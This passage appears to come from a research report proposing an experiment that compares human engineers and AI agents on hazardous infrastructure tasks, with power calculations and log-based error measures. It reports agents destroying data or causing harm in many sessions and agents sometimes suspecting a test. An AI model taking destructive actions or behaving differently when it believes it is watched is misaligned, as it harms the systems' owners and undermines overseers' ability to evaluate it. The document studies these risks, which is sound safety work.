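A suitable study would expose a group of engineers and a group of agents to the same hazards in the same rebuilt systems. ROGUE-AI, which Wang and colleagues built to replay reported incidents, provides much of the method, including a matched control for each incident. It rebuilds incidents using only what the original reports support, fills gaps with neutral details, and adds no pressure or hints. Each incident cost an average of $3.28 to rebuild.

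Half of the scenarios should come from human accidents, because using only reported agent incidents, where agents have already failed, would bias the comparison against agents. One scenario could include two similar database servers, as at GitLab, and another could include a tool that removes servers without checking that the minimum capacity remains, as at Amazon. Each scenario needs a normal task that exposes the person or agent to the hazard but can be completed safely.

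Both arms would have the same permissions, documentation and guardrails. Engineers would work without AI tools, since otherwise the human arm would partly measure agents. Firms that expect people to supervise agents could add a third arm in which an engineer approves the agent's commands. Each engineer should see only one version of a scenario, either with the hazard or without it, because anyone who had already seen the hazard would recognise it. A computer would assign the versions at random, and code would check the final state of the files and databases for damage.

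For each arm, the researchers would subtract the damage rate in the controls from the damage rate with the hazard, as Wang and colleagues did. They would also record whether the participant completed the task.

### How many sessions it would take

Suppose one arm destroys data in 2% of hazard sessions and the other in 4%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of sessions needed in each arm is then approximately

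n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.02 and 0.04,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The study would need about 1,140 hazard sessions per arm, and about 23 sessions in one arm and 46 in the other would end in damage. For 90% power, it would need about 1,520 sessions per arm.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but a careless engineer may be careless in several sessions, just as agents that share a flaw may make the same mistake. This correlation raises the variance, so the study needs more sessions.

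If each engineer does ten one-hour sessions, five with a hazard and five controls, and the correlation is 0.05, the required number of hazard sessions grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2. The human arm then needs about 1,370 hazard sessions and 274 engineers. Lin, Jones and colleagues paid their professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours of work. At that rate, the engineers would cost about $550,000.

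The cost depends heavily on how rare the damage is:

| Rates to tell apart | Sessions per arm, if independent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | About 11,700 |
| 0.02% and 0.04% | About 118,000 |

The first row may be enough to start with, because the five models Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions without an attacker. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from a rate of 20% would take about 48 engineers and $96,000 under the same assumptions.

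Agent sessions are inexpensive, but agents tend to repeat their errors in the same situation, so researchers should use as many different scenarios as they can instead of running a few of them many times. They should give people and agents the same mix of scenarios.

### One measure for everyday logs

The rate in the last row of the table is close to those reported for agents in everyday work, but no experiment with volunteers could measure such a rate. Researchers could measure it from company logs by running the hospitals' retract-and-reorder search on the commands of both people and agents. They would look for commands that delete, overwrite or disable something, and that the same person or agent quickly reverses and then repeats on a different target. Since these commands can be reversed, they would be near misses, such as restarting the wrong server or deleting a file that still had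 a copy, rather than destructive actions.

If these near misses were as common as the hospitals' wrong-patient events (54 per 100,000), a study would need about 44,000 commands per group to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. A company whose engineers issue 1,000 such commands a day would have enough in six or seven weeks, or somewhat longer if a few people make many of the errors. It would first have to label each command as a person's or an agent's.

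The raw counts could still mislead. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that undoing a merged change may reflect a redesign rather than a defect, and the same is true of commands. Some agents also undo things by design. One in *SREGym* tries a repair and reverses it if it fails, so its developers' log would contain many reversals that were not slips. Researchers would have to review a sample of events from each group to see how many were errors.

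A harder problem is that someone who never notices an error never reverses it. The experiment could correct for this, because its checks would reveal every wrong action, including those that the participant missed. The estimated error rate in the logs would then be

flagged rate × share confirmed as errors ÷ share of errors that the group reverses

Suppose engineers have 60 flagged events per 100,000 commands and agents have 30, and reviewers confirm 75% of them as errors in each group. That gives 45 confirmed errors for engineers and 22.5 for agents. If engineers reverse 60% of their errors and agents reverse 20%, dividing the confirmed errors by those shares gives estimates of 75 errors per 100,000 commands for engineers and about 113 for agents. Agents would then have 1.5 times as many errors as engineers, despite having half as many flags.

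### Objections to the design

Volunteers know they are being watched and will probably take more care than usual, which would make the measured human error rate too low. The researchers could reduce this effect by describing the study as one about troubleshooting, explaining the hazards only afterwards, and including enough controls that participants do not expect a trap every time. They could also compare how often the same engineers reverse commands in the experiment and in their ordinary work. A large difference would suggest that the setting had changed their behavior. Agents pose a similar problem because they sometimes suspect a test, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation.

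A replica also lacks real stakes, so some participants may be less careful than they are at work. Others may do better than they would in a real outage because they are rested and no website is down. Researchers could pay a bonus for finishing without damage and run some sessions late in the day with alerts and a deadline, but neither measure would recreate the conditions of the GitLab incident. The absolute error rates for people and agents would therefore remain doubtful, and the ratio between them would be reliable only if the artificial setting affected both groups to a similar degree.

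People willing to spend ten hours on an experiment may differ from those who hold production credentials. Recruiting through employers would help, particularly if a company let its administrators take part during working hours and let researchers search its logs.

New models may appear before the engineers have finished, but the human arm needs to run only once for a given set of tools, and the researchers can test each new model on the same scenarios. Rerunning the ROGUE-AI incidents costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. The scenarios would have to stay private, because training on them would teach a model where the traps are.
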